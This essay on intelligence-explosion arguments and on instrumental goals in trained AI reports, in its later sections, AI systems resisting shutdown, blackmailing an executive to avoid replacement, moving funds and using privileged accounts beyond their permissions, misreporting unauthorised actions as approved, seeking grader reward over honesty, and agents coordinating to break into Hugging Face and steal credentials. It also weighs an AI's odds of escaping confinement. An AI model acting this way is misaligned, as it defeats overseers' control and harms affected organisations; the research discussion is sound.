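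Chan and colleagues argue that a larger workforce would matter because progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. This makes it plausible that extra researchers would help, though perhaps by less than losing researchers would hurt. A company that loses nine-tenths of its staff has to drop many of its best projects, but if it instead grew tenfold, it might have to put many of its staff on worse ones.

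The second part of the argument depends on growth in the workforce. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They then use estimates of r from past AI research, which are uncertain but mostly above 1, to estimate how much progress might accelerate. In their calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

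The result also depends on how much adding researchers speeds up discovery. The averages in this calculation imply that twice as many researchers make discoveries about 2.6 times as fast. Ord notes that economists usually expect the rate to less than double, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have trouble coordinating. If r were still about 1.4 but twice as many researchers made discoveries only twice as fast, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last. Progress would then take about 23 months to become ten times as fast, which is still a short time for governments to respond.

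Chan and colleagues recognise that efficiency is an imperfect stand-in for intelligence, and they describe two ways to interpret the model. If software needs less compute to run, the same compute supports more researchers, as in Eth and Davidson's version. If it needs less compute to train, developers can use the same compute to produce a more capable system. The calculation then depends on the assumption that a gain in capability is worth a proportionate increase in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable. It is a slightly different form of Chalmers's premise, and it could be too cautious, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

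Acceleration would also make a small lead more valuable. If one company is three months ahead of another and reaches ten times today's pace first, three months of its work would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues warn that a modest lead could become decisive in this way, although they add that the spread of technology to rivals could help prevent it.

They judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They also describe several frictions that could slow progress: good ideas become harder to find, experiments need compute, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training runs can take three months or more. They argue that these frictions might not be strong enough to prevent an explosion, though they don't claim that one is certain, and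 they acknowledge that direct evidence about some of the frictions is lacking.

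## The case that growth would slow

Most sceptics of an intelligence explosion accept that AI will help build better AI, but doubt that the gains would stay large enough for long enough to make machines far more intelligent than people. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom expect to follow.

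Those who argue that AI would leave human intelligence far behind expect a great deal of growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims need very strong evidence, partly because many things grow rapidly for a while and then level off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations instead projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

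*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, takes the singularity hypothesis to be that technology will progress rapidly once AI can contribute to AI research. This is a weaker claim than that machines will become vastly more intelligent than people, so it needs less evidence. It would be true if ten years of progress took one year, even if no machine became a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

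### Harder ideas

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The first fish are easy to catch, but the ones left are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 US-approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. An AI might be a better researcher than a person, but it would still be left with the harder discoveries.

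Computer chips are the standard example. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in the industry fell by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years.

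These figures don't by themselves show that a feedback loop would slow down. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about four times, while chip density doubled about 21 times. If the total effort to date grew about as fast as the yearly effort, density doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort. In Eth and Davidson's model, that makes r about 5, far above 1, the level at which progress starts to accelerate. Progress in chip density didn't explode, because denser chips did not produce a proportionate number of new chip researchers. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get much harder to find, provided that each gain adds enough to the research workforce.

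Thorstad's argument is stronger against the assumption that r stays constant. Even a slow decline in research productivity adds up over many rounds of self-improvement. Suppose r starts at 1.4 and falls by 10% with each doubling of software efficiency. After four doublings, r is about 0.92, so progress is slowing by the time software is 16 times as efficient. That gain would be large, but far smaller than Bostrom's thousandfold.

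### One slow input

Growth can also slow because one part of a process can't be sped up. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can go faster and the rest can't. However much that nine-tenths speeds up, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several inputs that could hold AI research back in this way, including high-quality data, compute for training and, if AI systems lack the "taste" to choose good research projects, human labour. The most discussed input is compute for experiments. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea for improving AI will work until they have tried it, so a million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

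How much this matters depends on how well researchers' thinking can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, and a company that wants the same output at the lowest cost responds by using 0.5% more labour per unit of compute, the elasticity is 0.5. A higher elasticity means the company can replace one input with the other more easily.

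A common formula gives research output when the two inputs have equal weights:

Output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

Suppose today's compute, labour and output all equal 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(½/compute + ½/labour). Tripling labour while compute stays fixed raises output to 1/(½ + 1/6) = 1.5. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and output approaches 1/½ = 2. Similarly, if each result took half a day of thinking and then half a day of computing, infinitely fast thinking would only double output, because the computing would still take half a day.

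Research output has a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1, because ρ is then negative and the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The ceiling is 2^(elasticity/(1 − elasticity)), which is 2 for an elasticity of 0.5 and 2^4 = 16 for an elasticity of 0.8. The table shows research output, as a multiple of today's, when only labour increases.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
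|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

Output here means the pace of software progress, so a ceiling of 16 would still allow 16 years of progress in one year at first. But progress could not keep accelerating, because each new idea would take more experiments as ideas got harder to find, and a company at its ceiling could not compensate by adding researchers.

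The elasticity for AI research is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it in two ways and got conflicting answers. The research group Epoch AI borrowed an estimate of 0.7 from US manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of five or six times today's pace.

### More from the same chips

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to distrust such borrowed figures. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. When eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every colleague rose from the level of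 the median employee to that of the best, their median answer was six times. Better researchers would design more informative experiments, stop failing runs early and test ideas on smaller models, an option that has no equivalent in a factory that makes washing machines.

Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies take years to find production methods that suit the inputs they have. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their research in days or weeks.

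Another reply is that the second input is not fixed. Researchers need compute to run experiments, and more efficient software lets them run more experiments on the same chips. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. In the formula, doubling both inputs doubles output whatever the elasticity is, so the ceiling doubles too. Whether progress accelerates then depends on r again.

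A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better software doesn't increase their number. But progress in algorithms didn't slow over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. This is good evidence against the strict version of the objection, but weaker evidence about what would happen with fixed compute, since the total supply was growing enormously throughout. Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on that growth.

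Forethought concludes that the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which implies a ceiling of at least 32 times today's pace. As the table shows, a ceiling that high makes little difference at first but a large one later. The same note puts the chance of a software explosion at 10–40%, even with compute bottlenecks. To meet its high bar for an explosion, effective training compute must grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. This measure counts gains from better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

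### Physical limits, and what extra computing buys

Moore's law also illustrates Thorstad's argument from physical limits. Packing more transistors into the same area means putting more energy through it, and too much energy overheats the chip. New factories cost billions of dollars. The best circuits use transistors only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, a scale at which quantum effects start to interfere.

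These limits will eventually stop growth, but the argument works only if they are close. As Ord observed, even the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and a software explosion would not need better chips at all. Thorstad suggests that software may be near its limit too, because computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

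Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows less than proportionately with computing power. Thompson and colleagues surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, and found that performance in each improved only linearly while the computing power used grew exponentially. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, a claim Thorstad doubts is meaningful.

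A post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, models self-improvement under such diminishing returns. If a machine improved at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, one with an intelligence of a million would improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of a thousand. Intelligence would grow with time T roughly as T × log T, barely faster than linear growth.

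Part of this pattern comes from the choice of scale, as in Ord's example of chess ratings. Thorstad invites defenders to supply a measure of intelligence that shows exponential growth. Eth and Davidson's model avoids the problem by counting AI researchers instead, but more researchers of the same intelligence would be only a labour explosion. Thorstad's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that machines would far exceed human intelligence than to the claim that they would speed up research.

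The same gap appears in Chalmers's example of Alan Turing. Thorstad objects that it comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that gains would stay proportionate later. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him, yet they didn't invent the computer.

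### Naam's case against a fast takeoff

By autumn 2026, sceptics could test these arguments against data from AI companies. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of almost any other technology. But he calculates that the feedback loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself.

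At OpenAI, token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher rose by only 60%, or roughly 7% more experiments for each doubling of token use. OpenAI's models also needed human help on much shorter research tasks than people had expected from coding benchmarks. Anthropic reported that more powerful AI had been key to *maintaining* the pace of progress, which suggests that some of AI's help only offsets the growing difficulty of the work.

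In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam questions the value of running huge numbers of AI systems in parallel. In the experiments Naam reviews, adding agents often speeds up problem-solving but does little to help the systems solve harder problems, and the gains may stop altogether. If AI research needs new concepts, a million copies of today's models might not produce them.

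The figures about experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. A company's chips limit how many experiments it can run, and researchers may have used the extra tokens to plan better experiments or to do other work. A count of experiments also doesn't measure how useful each one was.

Naam's measurements also come from a loop that still includes people. By the arithmetic of Thorstad's algorithm, automating 90% of the research can speed it up at most tenfold, and automating 99% at most a hundredfold. The loop could therefore look weak until shortly before AI took over the last human tasks. AI could take over those tasks quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its AI research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026. Naam replies that returns would still diminish under full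 automation. They would, but perhaps slowly enough for progress to accelerate.

The size of the shortfall is also in doubt. Naam's chart of the loop cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who calculate that the loop is much closer to the threshold. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think it has been rising. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun but don't rule it out in the near future.

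In September, Naam saw no sign that progress was speeding up. In November, the evaluation organisation METR reported that progress had sped up at Anthropic and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* A one-off acceleration is still compatible with Naam's view, because a feedback loop can speed up research without being strong enough to keep speeding it up.

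### Inventing a system and putting it to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual change for another reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use them, and their spread through the economy, and each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and companies have to build a safety record before they expand.

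They think the outside world also limits invention. For instance, developers of self-driving cars learn from cars on real roads, and safety limits how quickly they can add more. They also say that people who research AI tend to crowd around fashionable ideas, so publishing more papers doesn't bring a proportionate gain in understanding. If AI systems doing research inherited that habit, millions of them might explore the same few ideas.

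This is a persuasive account of why hospitals and factories change slowly. It is weaker for AI research, because an AI company can use a new system in its own work without waiting for customers or regulators, and a mistake usually wastes only some compute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, argues that AI research also resembles mathematics and competitive programming. AI has gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years in fields like these, where people can check the answers and AI can practise thousands of times. Patel expects the same in AI research, followed by radically faster progress in algorithms.

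Patel's argument is strongest for problems with a quick test, such as making a training run cheaper. It is harder to check whether a system has become better at running a business or treating patients. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capabilities, which help to optimise AI research, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could improve explosively while broad ones improve at a more ordinary pace, particularly if the broad ones depend on experience that is slow to collect. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about most of the world even if they are wrong about what happens inside AI companies.

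### Whether an AI would want a successor

The remaining argument is that an AI able to improve itself might have good reason to refuse. Peter Salib, a law professor, makes this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). People worry that machines more capable than themselves might have different goals and get their way. An AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same danger. Unless it knows how to pass on its goals reliably, the successor could compete with it or switch it off. Omohundro expects systems to deliberate carefully before modifying themselves because of the same concern, but Salib thinks it will often stop them.

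Whether the danger outweighs the benefit depends on the size of the improvement. Suppose the pi machine can compute one trillion digits as it is, and a successor would compute two trillion if it shared the machine's goal and none if it didn't. The machine should build the successor only if the chance that it shares the goal is above 50%. But if the successor could compute a thousand trillion digits, a chance just over 0.1% would be enough. Salib's argument is therefore stronger for agents with modest goals, or for small improvements, than for an expected-utility maximiser whose goal has no limit.

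Many improvements, such as faster chips, better software tools and extra copies of the same system, would also make an agent more capable without changing its goals or requiring a new mind. An AI skilled enough to redesign itself might also be skilled enough to work out how to preserve its goals, in which case the danger Salib describes would only delay its self-improvement.

The argument also assumes that the AI cares what happens after its current task, and that the decision is up to the AI. A system that only wants to finish today's experiment has no reason to worry about the model its work will help train next year. A system that does worry would have to refuse the work or sabotage it, and its developers might notice and train it to cooperate, or use another system. Competition could also weaken its reasons for refusing, because it gains less if it expects a rival to build a more capable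 system anyway. People already have the reason for caution that Salib attributes to machines, yet AI companies continue to build more capable systems.

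## What the behaviour of trained systems shows

Whether an AI system would refuse to build a successor, or would seize someone else's computers, depends on its goals. Omohundro and Bostrom wrote before anyone had built a capable general-purpose system, so they could only reason about the goals one might have. Researchers can now test systems whose goals come from training, and those goals are not much like the random draws in Gallow's model.

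### How training produces goals

Developers do not write a final goal into a language model. They first train it to predict text, then on worked examples and comparisons between better and worse answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks. A grader, usually a program or another model, scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model's goals are whatever this process happened to strengthen, and people have to infer them from what the model does.

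Thorstad describes two ways training can go wrong. First, the reward may not match what the developers care about. One agent, rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible, learned to put a bucket over its head. Second, the reward may be right, but the agent may learn to value something that matched it only during training. An agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys as well, and when researchers gave it plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

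Both mistaken goals are similar to the intended one, and a goal drawn at random from all possible goals would almost never be so similar. This is only partly reassuring, because the second agent came to pursue an instrumental goal, collecting keys, for its own sake. Keys are useful only for opening chests, whereas resources are useful for far more tasks.

### Three routes to resource-seeking

One way a system can come to seek resources is by working out that more of them would help with its task, as Omohundro and Bostrom describe. It can repeat this reasoning with every new task.

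Training can also teach a system to seek resources. If obtaining extra passwords, memory or information helps with many of its training tasks, reinforcement learning will strengthen the habit of obtaining them. The system may then do so in new situations, even when it has no plan for using what it gets.

Competition between systems could have the same effect without any reasoning or training. If agents that gather resources get copied more often, they will eventually outnumber the rest. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses an evolutionary model to show how. In each generation, every copy of an agent faces the same situation, which rewards one of two actions, and a lineage dies out if all its members choose the other. Suppose the actions are doing the assigned task and gathering resources, and each copy leaves three copies if it chooses the rewarded action and none otherwise. Over ten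 generations, the task is rewarded eight times and gathering twice. A lineage that always does the task dies out the first time gathering is rewarded. If 95% of its members do the task in each generation, the lineage grows about 98-fold, and if 80% do, about 396-fold. Growth is fastest at 80%, because the share of members gathering resources then equals the share of generations in which gathering is rewarded.

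In the main version of that model, the agent's users give the rewards. As long as people decide which systems to copy, competition favours resource-gathering only where they reward it, knowingly or not. Competition would become a stronger force if agents could earn money and rent computers to run more copies of themselves. The evidence so far is mostly about reasoning and training.

### Shortcuts at work

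*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven tasks of the kind a remote office worker might do, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Three of the shortcuts involved taking resources: moving cloud-computing credits from another team's budget, submitting a job through an account with special privileges, and drawing on a restricted reserve of funds. Others involved disabling a scheduled shutdown or overriding a maintenance stop. The instructions never suggested the shortcut, so the model had to find it among the files and tools.

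Each model did eight versions of every task, three times per version, for a total of 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), including some where the rules allowed it. The table shows six of the eight versions.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| The rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route works | 4 |
| The same, but the prompt calls success critical | 4 |
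| The same, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | 17 |
| The rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| The rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route fails | 37 |

The models almost never took a permitted shortcut that didn't help with the task. We would expect this if they chose shortcuts by reasoning about the task, but not if they simply liked having other teams' money. The transcripts also support the first explanation. In 83 of the 86 cases, the model was clearly using the shortcut to complete its task, and in 74 of those it had tried the official route first.

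The amounts were modest. In one run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short after trying the approved savings, so it moved exactly 500 from another team's budget and noted that the finance department could sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished. But these tasks had limited goals, more like fetching milk than computing pi. GLM-5.1 had no use for more credits once it had covered the shortfall, so we can't infer from its restraint what it would do with a goal that never ends.

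Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. All of these systems can identify that a transfer would fix the budget, so the difference must lie in how strongly the rules influence them. That influence is also easy to change. In a follow-up on the two Gemini models, a reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules cut shortcuts from 13 runs in 18 to 4. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users, although some models' final reports described unauthorised actions as approved.

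### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 prompts that cover evading shutdown, hacking computers, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. Another model judges whether each answer contains instrumental reasoning.

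In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran the benchmark on 16 versions of the model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive points in its training. After training on worked examples, 25% of its answers contained such reasoning. Training on comparisons between answers raised the share to 38%. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, first raised it to 46% and then lowered it to 12%. A larger model in the same family started at 36% and ended at 22%.

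More reinforcement learning does not necessarily make models talk more about instrumental goals. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this sort of training narrows a model towards the reasoning that its checker rewards. Taking control of a server doesn't help a model prove a theorem, so training on such problems does little to reinforce that behaviour. Training on long tasks with real tools, where extra access often helps, could have a different effect.

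The benchmark is also a weak guide to how a model would act, because it grades only what the model writes, in a setting with nothing to seize. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers overall, but on only 55% at the step where the rate peaked. The direction of change is therefore more reliable than any single measured rate.

### Staying switched on

Tests of self-preservation have had more publicity than tests of resource-seeking. In February 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, showed a robot controlled by a language model resisting shutdown. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it.

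The demonstration followed a 2025 experiment in which Palisade gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and some other models sabotaged the shutdown script so that they could finish.

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models had been told both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from doing so. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. With the original instructions, Gemini went straight on to the next problem, which led to its shutdown, in 7% of runs. Even an attempt to hand in its answers early counted as a failure to comply. When the researchers added a warning of a possible shutdown and an instruction to allow it, compliance rose to 84%. When they added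 that this instruction took precedence over everything else, compliance reached 100%, and it stayed there when they told Gemini that they would wipe it and install a newer model. The same wording worked on o3 and another OpenAI model. In many of the runs where Gemini did not comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that getting round the shutdown was the real puzzle.

Palisade's researchers found that their own clarified instructions did not stop every model. But they agree with the DeepMind team that the models were mainly trying to finish the task and did not show a general desire to survive.

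People disagree about how reassuring this is. Those who expect instrumental convergence point out that they predicted a system would try to stay on in order to finish its task, and that a system which rediscovers this reasoning in every task needs no built-in survival drive. Optimists reply that if a system takes its goals from its instructions, people can also instruct it to put allowing shutdown first. Both points seem right, though a single sentence fixed this test because the researchers already knew what to forbid, and it is harder to write one that covers every useful action a capable system might think of.

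Other results fit the instrumental explanation less well. In Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, a model working for a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Most models blackmailed the executive in at least some runs. They still did when Anthropic gave them no particular goal and told them the replacement would share their goals. By Bostrom's reasoning, an agent whose successor will do the same work has little reason to resist replacement. Some models distrusted that assurance, but others simply asserted that self-preservation was important.

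Models that resist shutdown may be imitating people. A 2026 study from the University of California found models acting to protect *other* models from shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models could be reproducing patterns in human writing, in which people try to save loved ones and even strangers, or could have a general aversion to harming other agents. If imitation explains the behaviour, a survival tendency could appear in a system that does no instrumental reasoning. The tendency would then be weak evidence that the system will also seek resources, though it could still make the system harder to switch off.

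### Working for the grader

A system can behave perfectly in training because it has the goal its developers intended or because its goal is a high score. The two goals produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Krakovna and Kramar assumed that a system learns a goal at random from those that fit its training equally well.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model seeks reward. They wrote two sets of documents and trained a copy of the same model on each. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the model isn't seeking reward, the two copies should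 behave much the same. The more closely their behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the more the model is seeking reward.

Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. An early version broke a promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Coding tests with trivial preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, showed a similar trend. Over the run, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, while their choices between other parties changed much less.

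The likely reason is that working out what the grader rewards helps in every task, whereas most tricks help in only a few. Suppose a model gets 1,000 practice runs. If they all involve the same kind of puzzle, a trick for that puzzle can be rewarded 1,000 times. If they are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, a trick for one kind can be rewarded only 10 times, but pleasing the grader can still be rewarded 1,000 times. For a fixed amount of training, greater variety should therefore favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

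This is evidence against random selection, because the late versions of o3 had moved in a consistent direction. It also undermines the usual remedy for a goal that generalises badly, which is to train on a wider range of situations. Greater variety would teach the chest-opening agent that keys aren't the goal, but it gives a reward-seeker more practice at working out what graders reward.

High reward isn't a resource, and a system that wants only high reward may behave well as long as a competent evaluator is assigning it. The experiment is still indirectly relevant to resource-seeking in two ways. First, gathering resources is another strategy that could help in many environments, so the same process might favour it, although Højmark and colleagues did not test this. Second, a system that wants high reward has a reason to gain control over whatever assigns it, and Højmark and colleagues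 note that, in the extreme, it might try to seize the reward process itself.

### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

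According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), most of the agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They did not need to look for the answers there, because they had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed, wrongly, that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify a flag obtained in the wrong way.

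The investigators used AI to label the motives that 100 agents expressed as they joined the attack, and did not check the labels closely. Ninety-seven agents were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or in records of earlier attempts, and 66 in acquiring infrastructure or login credentials that the group could share. Agents also broke into an outside company's computing environment to get better internet access, and obtained administrator credentials for OpenAI's own package repository, which supplied their software.

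This is strong evidence that current systems will seek resources nobody offered them. Much of this behaviour looks like reasoning from the task, since internet access and credentials were useful for attacking the scorer. However, METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something interesting. Forty-four of the 100 expressed a motive labelled "opportunistic exploration". That is more like a habit that training has strengthened, though METR did not examine how training had shaped the agents.

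The agents cared much less about their own survival, or even their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances or end their run, because the results would help the others. One agent with a large budget left judged that its own prospects were already near zero and concluded that the sacrifice was rational. The reasoning of Omohundro's chess robot could explain such sacrifices if all the agents were working towards one total. But each had its own task, and many helped others with no benefit to themselves. Neither pure self-interest nor concern only for their own reward explains this behaviour.

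Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find agents stealing answer keys. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) argues that the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the cheating of six months earlier, when single agents typically edited a test or peeked at an answer file. Cotra worries that a similar group might next try to keep itself running secretly inside an AI company. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, and their goals centred on a benchmark. The setting also encouraged them, since they had instructions to hack and many had no legitimate way to succeed, the same condition that produced the most shortcuts in the office tasks.

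In one reported case, resource-seeking was less connected to a task. A team associated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that ROME, a coding agent, had started mining cryptocurrency on the computers used for its training and had opened a connection to an outside machine, though none of its tasks called for either. The team attributed this to reinforcement learning with tools. The case is striking because money is such a general resource, but one uncontrolled observation isn't enough to tell whether the agent had learned to seek resources or was trying out commands it had seen in its training data.

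### Knowing the limits and keeping to them

Thorstad thinks stories about machines misreading their goals are out of date, because language models understand what people mean. If designers had to write goals as formulas, a machine with the goal "cure cancer as quickly as possible" might give everyone tumours to experiment on. But when Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim and asked whether it would do this, it refused, explaining that the point of curing cancer was to reduce suffering. Thorstad also expects broader training to make mistaken goals less likely, much as it does in people.

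The office tasks partly support Thorstad. When the task could be done honestly, the models completed it through official channels in 96% of runs, even though a quicker option was often available. An expected-utility maximiser that cared only about finishing would have had no reason to avoid the quicker option.

But a system that understands a limit may still break it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often acknowledged that doing so was outside the scope of their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it would be social engineering. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent reasoned that the exploit was out of scope, but "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

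It is also unclear whether newer models are more restrained. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. These evaluations are a better guide to resource-seeking than a conversation about curing cancer, because they test what a model does when the forbidden option is the one that works, rather than whether it knows what is wrong with a plan.

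*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, raises a different doubt about whether these systems pursue goals consistently enough to be dangerous in the way Bostrom feared. Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times and gets it wrong 40 times. If the 40 wrong answers are all the same, the error is systematic, as it would be if the model were aiming at the wrong target. If they are scattered, the error comes from inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their errors that came from inconsistency. They therefore expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal.

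This variation between runs counts against treating today's models as maximisers with a single fixed goal. It does less to answer the worry that AI would seek resources, because a model can still act purposefully within each run. Gemini 3.1 Pro took a shortcut in about one run in six, which makes it unpredictable, but the typical shortcut was a sensible way to finish the task. Rare behaviour can also spread once agents can communicate. One agent set up the main message board in July, and within a few hours more than 50 others were using it.

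## Whether taking resources would pay better than trading

In the office tasks, the models usually went through official channels even when a shortcut would have been quicker. An AI system that wanted resources of its own would face a similar choice between earning them through paid work and trying to take them. The better option for the system depends on how likely an attempt to take them is to succeed, what happens if it fails, what people offer for the system's cooperation, and how much it values having more than they offer.

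### The calculation

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk transcribed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Salamon imagines a young AI that its developers have confined. If it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down by the developers. If it cooperates, it gets a small reward. The AI picks the option with the higher expected value, as the pi machine does when deciding whether to go after a larger cluster.

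Suppose an agent can keep 1 unit of resources by trading, or try to seize 1,000 and end up with nothing if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, as the pi machine does, it will try to seize them whenever its chance of success is above 0.1%. An agent that values x units at x/(x + 1) would value 1 unit at 0.5 and 1,000 units at about 0.999, so it would need a chance slightly above 50%. This second agent is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a certain amount to a gamble that gives the same amount on average.

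A better offer has very different effects on the two agents.

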